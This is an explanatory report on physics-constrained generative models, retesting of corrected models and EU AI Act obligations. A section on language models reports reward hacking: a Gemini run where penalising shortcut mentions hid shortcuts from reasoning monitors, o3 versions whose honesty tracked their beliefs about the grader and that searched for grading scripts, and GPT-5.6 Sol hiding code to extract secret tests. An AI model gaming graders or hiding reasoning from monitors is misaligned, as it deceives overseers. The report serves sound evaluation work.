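- Diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models turn random noise into a field over many small steps, which is called sampling. A program can correct the field between steps. The weights stay the same and engineers can add new laws later, but each field takes longer to generate.

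### The right total with the wrong values

Exact enforcement guarantees only that the output satisfies the law engineers wrote down. For example, if four grid cells should hold 100 units of water in total and a model predicts 80, multiplying every cell by 1.25 corrects the total. Adding 5 units to every cell also corrects it, with the smallest possible sum of squared changes.

| Cell | True value | Prediction | Multiplied by 1.25 | With 5 added |
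|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 15 | 17 |
| 3 | 30 | 38 | 47.5 | 43 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 |

Both corrections reduce the residual of the total to zero, but they leave every cell wrong, including cell 1, which was right before. Multiplying also raises the sum of the errors from 36 to 40. A local law is stricter, because it requires the water in each cell to change only by the amount that flows across the cell's edges, falls as rain or evaporates.

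*WIND* (Aich, Fürst and colleagues, 2026) keeps the global mass of dry air constant while a weather foundation model samples. At each step, a program calculates this mass in the predicted atmosphere, compares it with the mass at the start of the forecast, and nudges the field towards the starting value. The correction kept the mass at the target throughout a four-year run, whereas the mass drifted away after about 200 days without it. It did not make 14-day forecasts less accurate, but it did not improve rain forecasts. Aich and colleagues point out that WIND doesn't enforce local conservation. It also can't enforce water or energy budgets, because its data lack the exchanges of water and heat at the surface.

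In June 2025, Utkarsh, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Constrained Flow Matching*, presented a method that can enforce several laws at once, including local ones. At each sampling step, the model makes a rough estimate u of the finished field, and the program shifts it:

corrected field = u − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹ h(u)

- h(u) lists the residuals of all the constraints.
- J records how much each residual changes when each value in the field changes.

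For the four cells, h is −20 and J is (1, 1, 1, 1), so the formula adds 5 to each cell. The program then moves the corrected field part of the way back towards the original noise and continues sampling from there. At the end, a final correction removes any remaining residual.

Enforcing local constraints can make generated fields much more accurate. In a test on Burgers' equation, which describes waves that steepen into shocks, with a fixed starting state, an older method called ECI matched the starting state exactly but didn't conserve mass. The mean squared error of its average field was 0.1. Utkarsh and colleagues enforced the starting state, the total mass and some local flow rules, and got an error of 0.0005. Adding more local rules improved the fields further.

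### PIRF: training on the residual

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PIRF*, published in September 2025, use the residual as a reward to fine-tune diffusion models. Each model generates fields for one equation, so these are much narrower than foundation models. The method repeats four steps:

1. Run the complete sampling process, from random noise to a finished field.
2. Compute the residual at every grid point. The reward is minus the mean squared residual.
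3. Work backwards through the sampling steps to find how the reward changes with each weight.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that raises the reward.

For Burgers' equation, the residual at a point is

∂u/∂t + u × ∂u/∂x − 0.01 × ∂²u/∂x²

where u is the speed of the fluid, t is time and x is position. The program estimates the derivatives from neighbouring grid points, which are 1/128 apart in both time and space. Suppose u is 0.50 at one point, 0.52 to its left and 0.48 to its right, and the slope is the same nearby. The slope is then −0.04 × 64 = −2.56, and the second term is −1.28. If u is 0.49 one time step earlier and 0.51 one step later, the first term is 0.02 × 64 = 1.28 and the residual is zero. If the later value is 0.52, the residual is 0.64, and the gradient pushes that value down.

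This gradient contains a separate correction for every grid point, whereas GRPO gives the whole output one score. Storing all the sampling steps takes a lot of memory, so Yuan and colleagues pass the gradient back only through the last step when sampling takes 80 steps, and through the last two when it takes 20.

Many earlier methods compute the residual on the network's estimate of the finished field, made while the field is still partly noise. That estimate is roughly an average of the fields that could still emerge, and an average of valid fields can be invalid. For example, 2 and −2 both satisfy u² = 4, but their average, 0, doesn't. PIRF avoids this error by computing the residual on the finished field.

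#### Guarding against unrealistic fields

A velocity field that is the same everywhere and never changes has a residual of exactly zero in Burgers' equation, so a model could earn the maximum reward by always generating one. PIRF has two safeguards against such shortcuts.

The first is to train only the layers that work at the highest resolution. The residual depends on neighbouring points, so these layers can reduce it, while the frozen layers preserve the large-scale pattern. In tests on Darcy flow (slow flow through porous material such as rock), training all the layers was unstable and eventually produced unnatural empty regions. Training only the low-resolution layers didn't work at all.

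The second is to keep the weights close to their original values. Yuan and colleagues stop training early and use a running average of the weights instead of the latest ones. Without this safeguard, a model of turbulent flow reached the lowest residual but generated distorted swirls.

Yuan and colleagues judged realism and variety by eye, so the evidence for these safeguards is weaker than the evidence that the residuals fell. These are the mean squared residuals with 80 sampling steps:

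| Equation | Training data | Before fine-tuning | After PIRF | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.011 | 0.201 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Darcy | 16.4 | 18.3 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Helmholtz (waves of one frequency) | 1.10 | 2.88 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Poisson (such as electric potential) | 1.20 | 4.84 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Kolmogorov (turbulent flow) | 14.0 | 206.2 | 19.3 | 51.0 |

With 20 steps, PIRF was again best on four equations. On Burgers' equation, however, its residual was 0.038, compared with 0.015 for a method that corrects each field during and after sampling.

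For four of the equations, the fine-tuned model's residual is lower than that of the training data, which came from conventional solvers. Yuan and colleagues present this as a strength, but the training data's residual partly reflects the difference between the solver's numerical method and the formula used for the check. On Darcy flow, where its residual is 13 times lower, the model may have adapted to that formula without getting closer to real flow.

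### The weak-form residual

Differentiating a field amplifies noise. In August 2025, Tauberschmidt, Fellenz and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems*, used a residual that avoids much of this problem. They multiply the equation's residual by a smooth bump, called a test function, and add up the result over the area under the bump. The reward depends on the average over many bumps with random positions and sizes:

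weak residual = (1/N) × Σ (∫ residual × ψ)²

Here N is the number of bumps and ψ is the height of one bump at each point. Because the bump falls smoothly to zero at its edges, integration by parts can move derivatives from the field to the bump. For the equation −u″ = f, where the two marks mean differentiating twice, this gives

∫ (−u″ − f) × ψ = ∫ (−u × ψ″ − f × ψ)

The program no longer has to differentiate the model's noisy output, only the bump, which has an exact formula.

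Suppose f is 1, the grid points are 0.01 apart and one value of u is wrong by 0.001. Direct differentiation divides this error by the square of the spacing, so the residual at that point is wrong by 2 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 20, which is 20 times f. With the bump ψ = (1 − (s/0.1)²)², where s is the distance from its centre, ψ″ is −400 at the centre, so a wrong value there changes the integral by 0.001 × 0.01 × 400 = 0.004. That is about 4% of the term with f, which is about 0.107.

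The weak form can miss small-scale errors because positive and negative residuals under the same bump cancel, so Tauberschmidt and colleagues also report the ordinary, or strong, residual. In a test with Helmholtz waves, fine-tuning lowered the weak residual from 15 times that of correct reference fields to 4.3 times, and the strong residual from 25.5 times to 11.4 times. As a group, the generated fields also became more similar to the reference fields.

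In this test, the original training data came from waves that lose some energy, but the equation used for fine-tuning assumed no loss. Tauberschmidt and colleagues created this mismatch deliberately to see whether fine-tuning could correct it, and they treated the lossless equation as the truth. If real waves do lose energy, the same procedure would make the model less realistic even as its residual fell.

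Another of their tests shows that enforcing a constraint exactly can move an error elsewhere. The task was to calculate how an elastic sheet deforms when its edges move by set amounts. ECI matched the edges exactly, but its strong residual was 249 times the reference value. This is probably because overwriting the edge values leaves a jump between them and the neighbouring points, which produces a large residual when differentiated. The fine-tuned model had a very small error at the edges and a strong residual of 3.8 times the reference.

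### Physics against realistic variety

A model that always generates the same valid field has a low residual but is useless for estimating the range of possible outcomes. Baldan, Guardone and colleagues (2025), in *Physics vs Distributions*, a study first released in June 2025, therefore measure both the residual and the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the generated values to match the distribution of the real ones. These are the results for Darcy flow, with the distances multiplied by 100:

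| Method | Residual | Distance from real distribution |
|---|---|---|
| No physics | 4.159 | 0.059 |
| DiffusionPDE (correction while sampling) | 3.388 | 0.089 |
| CoCoGen (correction while sampling) | 1.320 | 0.249 |
| PBFM (Baldan and colleagues' method) | 0.838 | 0.138 |
| PIDM (penalty during training) | 0.022 | 3.103 |

PIDM's residual is 189 times lower than that of the model without physics, but its fields are 53 times further from the real distribution. Some of that gap may come from its different network design. PBFM cuts the residual to a fifth but roughly doubles the distance from the real distribution.

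PBFM applies the physical constraints during initial training rather than fine-tuning. The gradient that improves the match with the data can conflict with the one that lowers the residual. PBFM removes from each gradient the part that lies along the other, scales the remainders to the same length and adds them, which gives a direction that improves both. Combining the gradients this way helped only a little on its own. Most of the gain came from running the model forward for several steps during training and computing the residual on the nearly finished field.

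The two goals don't always conflict. On turbulent flow, PBFM lowered the residual by 41% and the distance by 42% compared with the model without physics. On airflow over a pitching wing, it lowered the residual by 97% and the distance by 33%. Baldan and colleagues also tried Utkarsh and colleagues' method on the wing. That method had the lowest residual, but its distance was 48% larger than that of the model without physics, and it took about 65 times as long as PBFM to generate a field.

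### Rewarding accurate rain forecasts

A reward can also measure how well a forecast matches what happened. *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (Sener, Avati and colleagues, October 2026) presents FitzRoy, an Apple model that forecasts rain over the continental United States up to 24 hours ahead. The model first learns to generate realistic rain maps by diffusion. During reinforcement learning, it generates ten maps for the same situation, and a program scores each against radar observations.

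For hourly rainfall, 90% of the reward comes from the fractions skill score (FSS), which compares the share of each 25-kilometre neighbourhood where rain exceeds a threshold:

FSS = 1 − Σ(F − O)² / Σ(F² + O²)

- F is the share in the forecast, and O is the share in the observations.
- Σ adds up all the neighbourhoods.

If a shower covers 20% of a neighbourhood and the forecast puts a shower of the same size elsewhere in it, the forecast and observed fractions, F and O, are both 0.2 and the score is 1. If the forecast shower covers 40%, the score is 0.8. A point-by-point score such as RMSE would penalise the misplaced shower twice and so favour a blurred forecast.

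The other 10% depends on frequency bias, which is the number of places where the forecast exceeds a threshold divided by the number where the observations do. The ideal value is 1. This part discourages the model from predicting too much or too little rain overall. Training also penalizes the model for moving too far from its original version.

Sener and colleagues tested the model on eight weeks from all four seasons, none of which were in its training data. Reinforcement learning improved the forecasts more than any other component they tested, including an existing government forecast used as an input. The gains lasted through all 24 hours and were largest for heavy rain, although the reward for hourly totals gave most weight to the lightest threshold. Forecasts also improved at thresholds and neighbourhood sizes that were not in the reward. They still had about as much fine detail as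 radar maps, so the gains didn't come from blurring.

FitzRoy's reward checks only whether the rain is in roughly the right place and amount, so it doesn't test any physical law. In the Texas floods of July 2025, more than 300 millimetres of rain fell, over ten times as much water as the air above a place holds on average, so wind must have carried most of it in from elsewhere. A water budget would check whether the forecast winds could supply that much.

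A skill reward also needs observations, so engineers can't use it on a simulation of a future climate, where a physical residual still works.

### Constraining a model and checking it again

Residuals and skill scores test only the fields a model generates. For a small enough model, a solver can check every possible input. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, March 2026) applies this check to models that predict whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. The models, which are not foundation models, take four numbers about a site and give a yes-or-no answer. They were trained on data from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake.

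Kumar wrote four rules:

- **Deep water:** predict no sliding if the groundwater is more than 5 metres down.
- **Shaking:** stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk.
- **Distance:** predict no sliding more than 2.5 kilometres from a riverbank or similar edge if shaking is below 0.35 g.
- **Flat ground:** the distance rule must hold at least where the slope is under 0.1%.

The main model sums the outputs of 100 decision trees, each of which applies up to five yes-or-no tests. The solver treats the trees as one logical formula and searches for an input that breaks a rule. For the distance rule, it found a violation in 0.19 seconds, at a site 2.501 kilometres from the edge. A search of 1.6 billion evenly spaced inputs had found no violations because the faulty region was narrower than the spacing between inputs.

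Kumar then retrained the models so that the predicted risk could move in only one direction as each constrained input increased, and checked them again. The table's second model type, an explainable boosting machine (EBM), adds up separate curves for each input and each pair of inputs.

| Model | Accuracy | Deep water | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, unconstrained | 82.5% | fails | fails | fails | fails |
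| Trees, three inputs constrained | 69.3% | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| EBM, shaking constrained | 70.5% | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| EBM, all inputs constrained | 67.2% | fails | passes | passes | passes |

The loss of accuracy is large, since always answering "no" would be right for about 58% of the sites. Even the last model predicts a 50.3% chance of sliding at a site with groundwater 5.003 metres down. The constraint makes the predicted risk fall as the water gets deeper, but doesn't ensure it falls below 50% by 5 metres.

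None of the 33 variants Kumar trained was both more than 80% accurate and fully compliant. Only the five in the table were formally checked against all four rules. Kumar tested all 33 against the shaking rule, using 120 sample profiles per model. These tests are enough to rule out the variants above 80% accuracy, because each broke the shaking rule on at least one profile, and a single violation means a model is not fully compliant.

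Kumar suggests overriding the output as a further step. A few lines of code could cap the risk at 50% wherever the deep-water or distance rule applies. Adding this cap to the constrained trees would satisfy all four rules, because the cap can't make the risk fall as shaking increases. It would probably reduce accuracy only slightly under the distance rule, which covers only four training sites. But the cap wouldn't change the model, and the prediction could jump at exactly 5 metres.

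### What else changes in the model

It is still unclear what fine-tuning does to the rest of the physics a model has learned. After PIRF, the trained layers might represent the equation better, or they might only smooth the field in a way that lowers the residual under the formula used in training. Yuan and colleagues' only numerical measure of physical accuracy is that same residual, which can't distinguish between these possibilities. Calculating the residual with a second formula for the same equation, or on a finer grid, would be a better test.

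Training a model to obey one physical law could make it violate another. A weather model could learn to conserve dry air by changing the pressure in a few regions, where its winds would then be inconsistent with the pressure. Checking the total mass wouldn't reveal this inconsistency. Comparing the model's embeddings before and after fine-tuning could show which physical quantities it still encodes, but not whether it uses them.

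## Retesting the corrected model and deciding whether to use it

A checker's error rate depends on the outputs it receives, and training changes those outputs. Suppose a model writes 100 driving plans, of which 40 are dangerous, and a checker catches 36 of those. The engineers then train the model against this checker. Afterwards, the model writes far fewer of the dangerous plans that the checker catches, but more of those that the checker misses:

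| Per 100 plans | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 12 |
| Dangerous and caught | 36 | 1 |
| Dangerous and passed | 4 | 11 |
| All plans that pass | 64 | 99 |

The model is safer, but the pass rate exaggerates the improvement. An engineer who still assumed the checker misses one dangerous plan in ten would conclude from the single rejection that almost no dangerous plans got through.

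A model checker doesn't make random mistakes, but it can't detect problems that the rules or the system model leave out. In the driving study, the fine-tuned model's left-turn plan no longer included a check for oncoming traffic, yet it satisfied all 15 rules, so retesting it against the same rules can't reveal the omission.

### A retest with 15 rules

One remedy is to train on 10 of the 15 rules and hold back the other 5 for the retest. A random split works badly because the rules overlap. In the driving study, turning right into the path of a car when the light isn't green breaks three rules at once. A random split would divide those three rules between training and the retest five times out of seven, and the model would then train on a near-copy of a test rule.

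Grouping the rules by hazard and holding back whole groups is better. A solver can test the split by searching for a behaviour that satisfies all ten training rules but breaks a held-back rule. If no such behaviour exists, that held-back rule adds nothing to the test.

The test is also unfair if it includes rules that can't be inferred from the model's instructions. An instruction to drive safely implies stopping for pedestrians, but it doesn't imply a local ban on turning right on red. Engineers can put such a rule in the prompt, and the test then measures whether the model follows a written rule it was never trained on.

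Here are invented results. The first four rows use 100 tasks each, with one plan per task, and a plan counts only if it satisfies every rule in the group:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ten training rules, training tasks | 30 | 97 |
| Ten training rules, new tasks | 31 | 88 |
| Five held-back rules, new tasks | 55 | 58 |
| No collision in a separate simulator, new tasks | 70 | 74 |
| Old tests of other skills (200 tasks) | 180 | 178 |

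The model applies the ten training rules to new tasks fairly well, but it has hardly improved at following other rules. If nine plans improved on the held-back rules and six got worse, the net gain of three could easily be chance. The six are worth examining because training may have made them worse. Generating several plans for each of those tasks would show whether the failures are consistent.

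The simulator result is more worrying. Only 74 plans avoided a collision, so at least 14 of the 88 that satisfied the training rules ended in a collision. Each of these collisions suggests a missing rule, a gap in the system model or a fault in the simulator.

Suppose the corrected model fails 12 old tests that it used to pass and passes 10 that it used to fail. The 95% interval for the change in its pass rate runs from a loss of 5.6 percentage points to a gain of 3.6. Finding "no significant loss" is therefore only weak evidence that the model hasn't become worse, and a team that can't accept a loss of 5 points needs more old tests.

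#### What makes a checker independent

A second program that checks the same formulas on the same system model can catch only software bugs. An independent checker needs its own description of the environment or a different kind of evidence, such as a simulator in which some drivers run red lights, or a person who watches the runs. If two checkers each miss 10% of dangerous plans and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of those plans get past both, but if they miss the same 10%, the second catches no dangerous plans that the first missed.

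Few robot studies report enough to decide whether a corrected model should be used. Li and colleagues list five quantities that papers on robot programs rarely state, including how often the judge is wrong and whether the agent can inspect the judge. They also cite a survey from October 2026 that found no robot work with independently verified recursive self-improvement.

Testers in simulation often create new tasks by changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting positions. By Li and colleagues' definition, held-out seeds test new instances of the same configuration, so they provide no evidence of how the model would perform in a different kitchen or with a different camera.

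Held-back rules are no longer useful for retesting once the team trains on them. If the model fails the five held-back rules and the team adds them to the training set, the next retest needs new rules, which can come from incident reports.

### Five failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign in the retest | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming the checker | The training checker's pass rate rises much more than the independent checker's | Have people review a random sample of passed outputs |
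| Refusing to act | Violations and completed tasks both fall | Count only tasks that are both safe and complete |
| Memorising the wording of rules | Results change when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't | Train on varied wordings and test on new ones |
| Losing other skills | The model fails old tests that it used to pass | Mix old tasks into the training data |
| Failing under new conditions | Results are good on new tasks at familiar sites and poor at new sites | Collect data there, or restrict where the model runs |

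"Gaming" here does not imply intent. If training rewards outputs that exploit the checker's mistakes, a model can learn to produce them even if it never represents the checker.

ManiGuard showed that a robot arm can seem safe because it fails to act, and a language model can seem safe because it refuses too much. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* therefore measures both how often a model answers harmful requests unsafely and how often it refuses harmless requests that look harmful. A planner needs both kinds of test too. For example, engineers can mix blocked routes with clear routes that have a car parked beside them, and count the unnecessary stops.

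To detect whether a model has memorised a rule's wording, engineers need to test it with both a reworded rule and a rule whose meaning has changed. "Turn right only if no car is coming from the left" can be reworded as "Never turn right in front of a car from the left", and the model should produce the same plan. In a country that drives on the left, the rule becomes "Turn left only if no car is coming from the right", and the plan has to change. A model that has memorised the original sentence may pass the first test and fail the second.

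### Evidence from language models

The clearest measurements of gaming come from language models, not robots or weather models. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model.

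Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. An engineer who monitored only the wording would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

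In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the drop, although the comparison covers only two runs.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains that good scores can't show whether a model does what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards, because both produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards the right thing. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed.

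They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

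The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. For the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general, so the difference between the copies is more informative than either rate. These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

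Højmark and colleagues put the belief into the weights because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. A release test has the same problem if the model can recognise it. There is no evidence that small robot planners reason about their graders, but a planner built on a large language model might, so some of its test runs should look exactly like ordinary use.

Engineers also need to keep the model from discovering the held-back rules. Højmark and colleagues report that in some settings, versions of o3 looked for the grading script or took similar steps in up to a third of runs. They also cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. Engineers can keep the held-back rules on a separate computer, limit the number of submissions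 and return only a final verdict.

### Good scores, wrong chemistry

An atmospheric model has a similar gap between its score and the behaviour the score should represent. *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science* (Kelp, Arzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the weather model Aurora that its developers fine-tuned to forecast air pollution. It predicts individual pollutants well for up to five days, but its forecasts don't preserve the relationship between nitrogen oxides and ozone, which are linked by chemical reactions in sunlight.

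Aurora had the inputs to learn the chemical relationship, but its training never included a check of it, so this isn't gaming. The case also doesn't show that fine-tuning destroyed an ability the original model had.

Kelp and colleagues recommend changing one input and checking whether the output responds plausibly. For example, raising a pollutant's emissions should raise its predicted concentration. This test can catch a model that predicts ozone mainly from temperature, an approach that may work until wildfire smoke changes the relationship between the two. The test works only if the model takes the relevant quantity as an input, and a plausible response doesn't prove that the model represents the process.

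Holding back whole regions and years gives a fairer test than a random split. Neighbouring places and consecutive days have similar weather, so a random split puts test cases next to training cases and makes the model look better than it is.

For large models, Kelp and colleagues consider checking outputs after training a higher priority than building physical laws into the training, because scientists know only some of the relevant laws and enforcing those can limit what a model learns from data. Keeping a law out of training also makes passing a later check on that law stronger evidence.

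### Retraining or rejecting bad outputs

Kim and colleagues divide runtime checks for robots into a decision gate, which rejects a plan and triggers a new one, and an action gate, which filters movements. The action gate can prevent a collision but can't detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a particular situation. The decision gate might detect this, but it can't guarantee that the arm stays clear of people while it moves.

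Retraining has a different weakness. Kim and colleagues point out that real-world data rarely include catastrophic failures, so a model has the fewest examples of the worst cases to learn from.

Retraining and runtime checks work well together. If 20% of a model's plans are dangerous and a gate catches 95% of those, 1% of all plans are dangerous and get through. Retraining that cuts the dangerous plans to 2% would reduce this to 0.1%, provided the gate still catches 95%. It may catch fewer if the engineers also used its checker as the training signal. In the example of 100 plans, that checker caught only one of the 12 dangerous plans the model wrote after training. The gate should include at least one check that was not used in training.

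Separate gates also make updates easier, because engineers can verify the gates independently of the model. In Corsi and colleagues' system, the certificate for the small safety network covers every message the large model could send. It stays valid after the large model is retrained, as long as the small network and its input limits don't change. But the retrained model's messages may fall outside the certified regions more often, so the team has to remeasure how often the shield intervenes and how many tasks succeed.

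A gate and retraining are both necessary when a failure is so common that constant rejections would disrupt the work, and so serious that the few left after retraining are unacceptable. For example, *SLoSa*'s retrained planner needed fewer repair rounds but still failed to produce a valid plan in more than a fifth of cases. A gate alone may be enough if violations of a formal rule are rare and the robot can safely wait for a new plan. Retraining alone is reasonable for output such as a draft flood map that an analyst always reviews.

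### The release decision

The team should set its limits before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to move them. A decision table for a corrected robot planner could look like this:

| Evidence required | Result that blocks release | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Training rules on new tasks | Any breach of a rule that protects people | Keep the old version and retrain |
| Held-back rules | More breaches than before, or any that could injure someone | Require a person to approve each plan |
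| Independent check of passed plans | A dangerous plan that the training checker passed | Correct the rules or system model before retraining |
| Share of tasks both safe and complete | Lower than the old version by more than the agreed margin | Keep the old version behind a shield |
| Old tests | Failure of any safety test that the old version passed | Restore the old version |
| Separate tests for night, wet floors and other conditions | Upper limit on violations above the tolerable rate | Allow use only in the conditions that passed |
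| Deliberately unsafe plans sent to the runtime gate | Any plan that reaches the motors | Keep the robot out of service |

Each condition tested separately needs enough failure-free runs of its own, because the zero-failure bound for the whole test set is weak evidence about the failure rate in a condition with only ten runs.

The old version is a sensible fallback only if it is acceptably safe. If the team retrained the model because the old version had injured someone, the fallback has to be manual operation or a shutdown. Even a model that passes every row can start in shadow mode, so that operators can compare its plans with the current system's.

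### When retraining creates new legal duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems and makes their providers, the companies that put them on the market, assess whether the systems comply. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if it meets either of two conditions:

- The initial assessment did not foresee or plan the change, and the change affects the system's compliance with the requirements.
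- The change alters the intended purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. How this applies to retraining depends on what the provider planned:

| Retraining | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The provider retrains a traffic-control model on a schedule, within performance limits that the first assessment covered | Probably not |
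| An unplanned correction fixes one fault but makes the model less accurate at night | Probably, if accuracy no longer meets the requirements |
| A company retrains the traffic-control model to manage a water supply | Yes, because the purpose is new |

The definition doesn't require the effect on compliance to be harmful, so an unplanned correction that makes a system safer might also count. Providers who expect to fine-tune on failures should therefore describe the procedure, the retests and the permitted range of change in the first assessment.

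A company that substantially modifies another provider's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the legal duties. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

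The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The amended dates are:

| Systems | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in road traffic or in water, gas and electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products covered by the EU laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system put on the market before its compliance date has to meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly after that date. The Act's recitals equate such a change with a substantial modification, so retraining an older system in 2029 could bring it under the requirements for the first time. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

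Many robots fall outside most of these rules. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which already included road vehicles. Only a few articles of the Act apply to products in that section, and they don't include the duty to reassess a modified system. Product-safety law for machinery and vehicles applies instead. The EU's Machinery Regulation has its own definition of a substantial modification, which includes digital changes that create new hazards.

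Technical standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management. Until the others appear, providers can't gain a presumption of compliance by following an official standard for testing accuracy or robustness.

#### Road vehicles

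The most specific guidance for AI in cars and trucks is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. It extends ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers harm from systems that work as designed but not well enough.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, manufacturers must derive safety requirements for the AI component from the hazards of the whole vehicle. They must then manage the training and test data, verify and validate the component, analyse how it could fail, and monitor it on the road. They use this evidence to support an assurance argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

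Retraining invalidates some of the evidence behind a safety argument. If engineers fine-tune a pedestrian detector on images of cyclists it missed, the old test results no longer apply to the new weights, and the added images change the balance of the training data. The hazard analysis and the tests of a separate emergency brake may still hold. The team has to review the argument and decide which evidence to replace.

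The specification also covers confidence in development tools. A checker that selects training data acts much like such a tool, since its mistakes can end up in the model. If the checker is treated as one, a manufacturer would need evidence of its error rate as well as the detector's.
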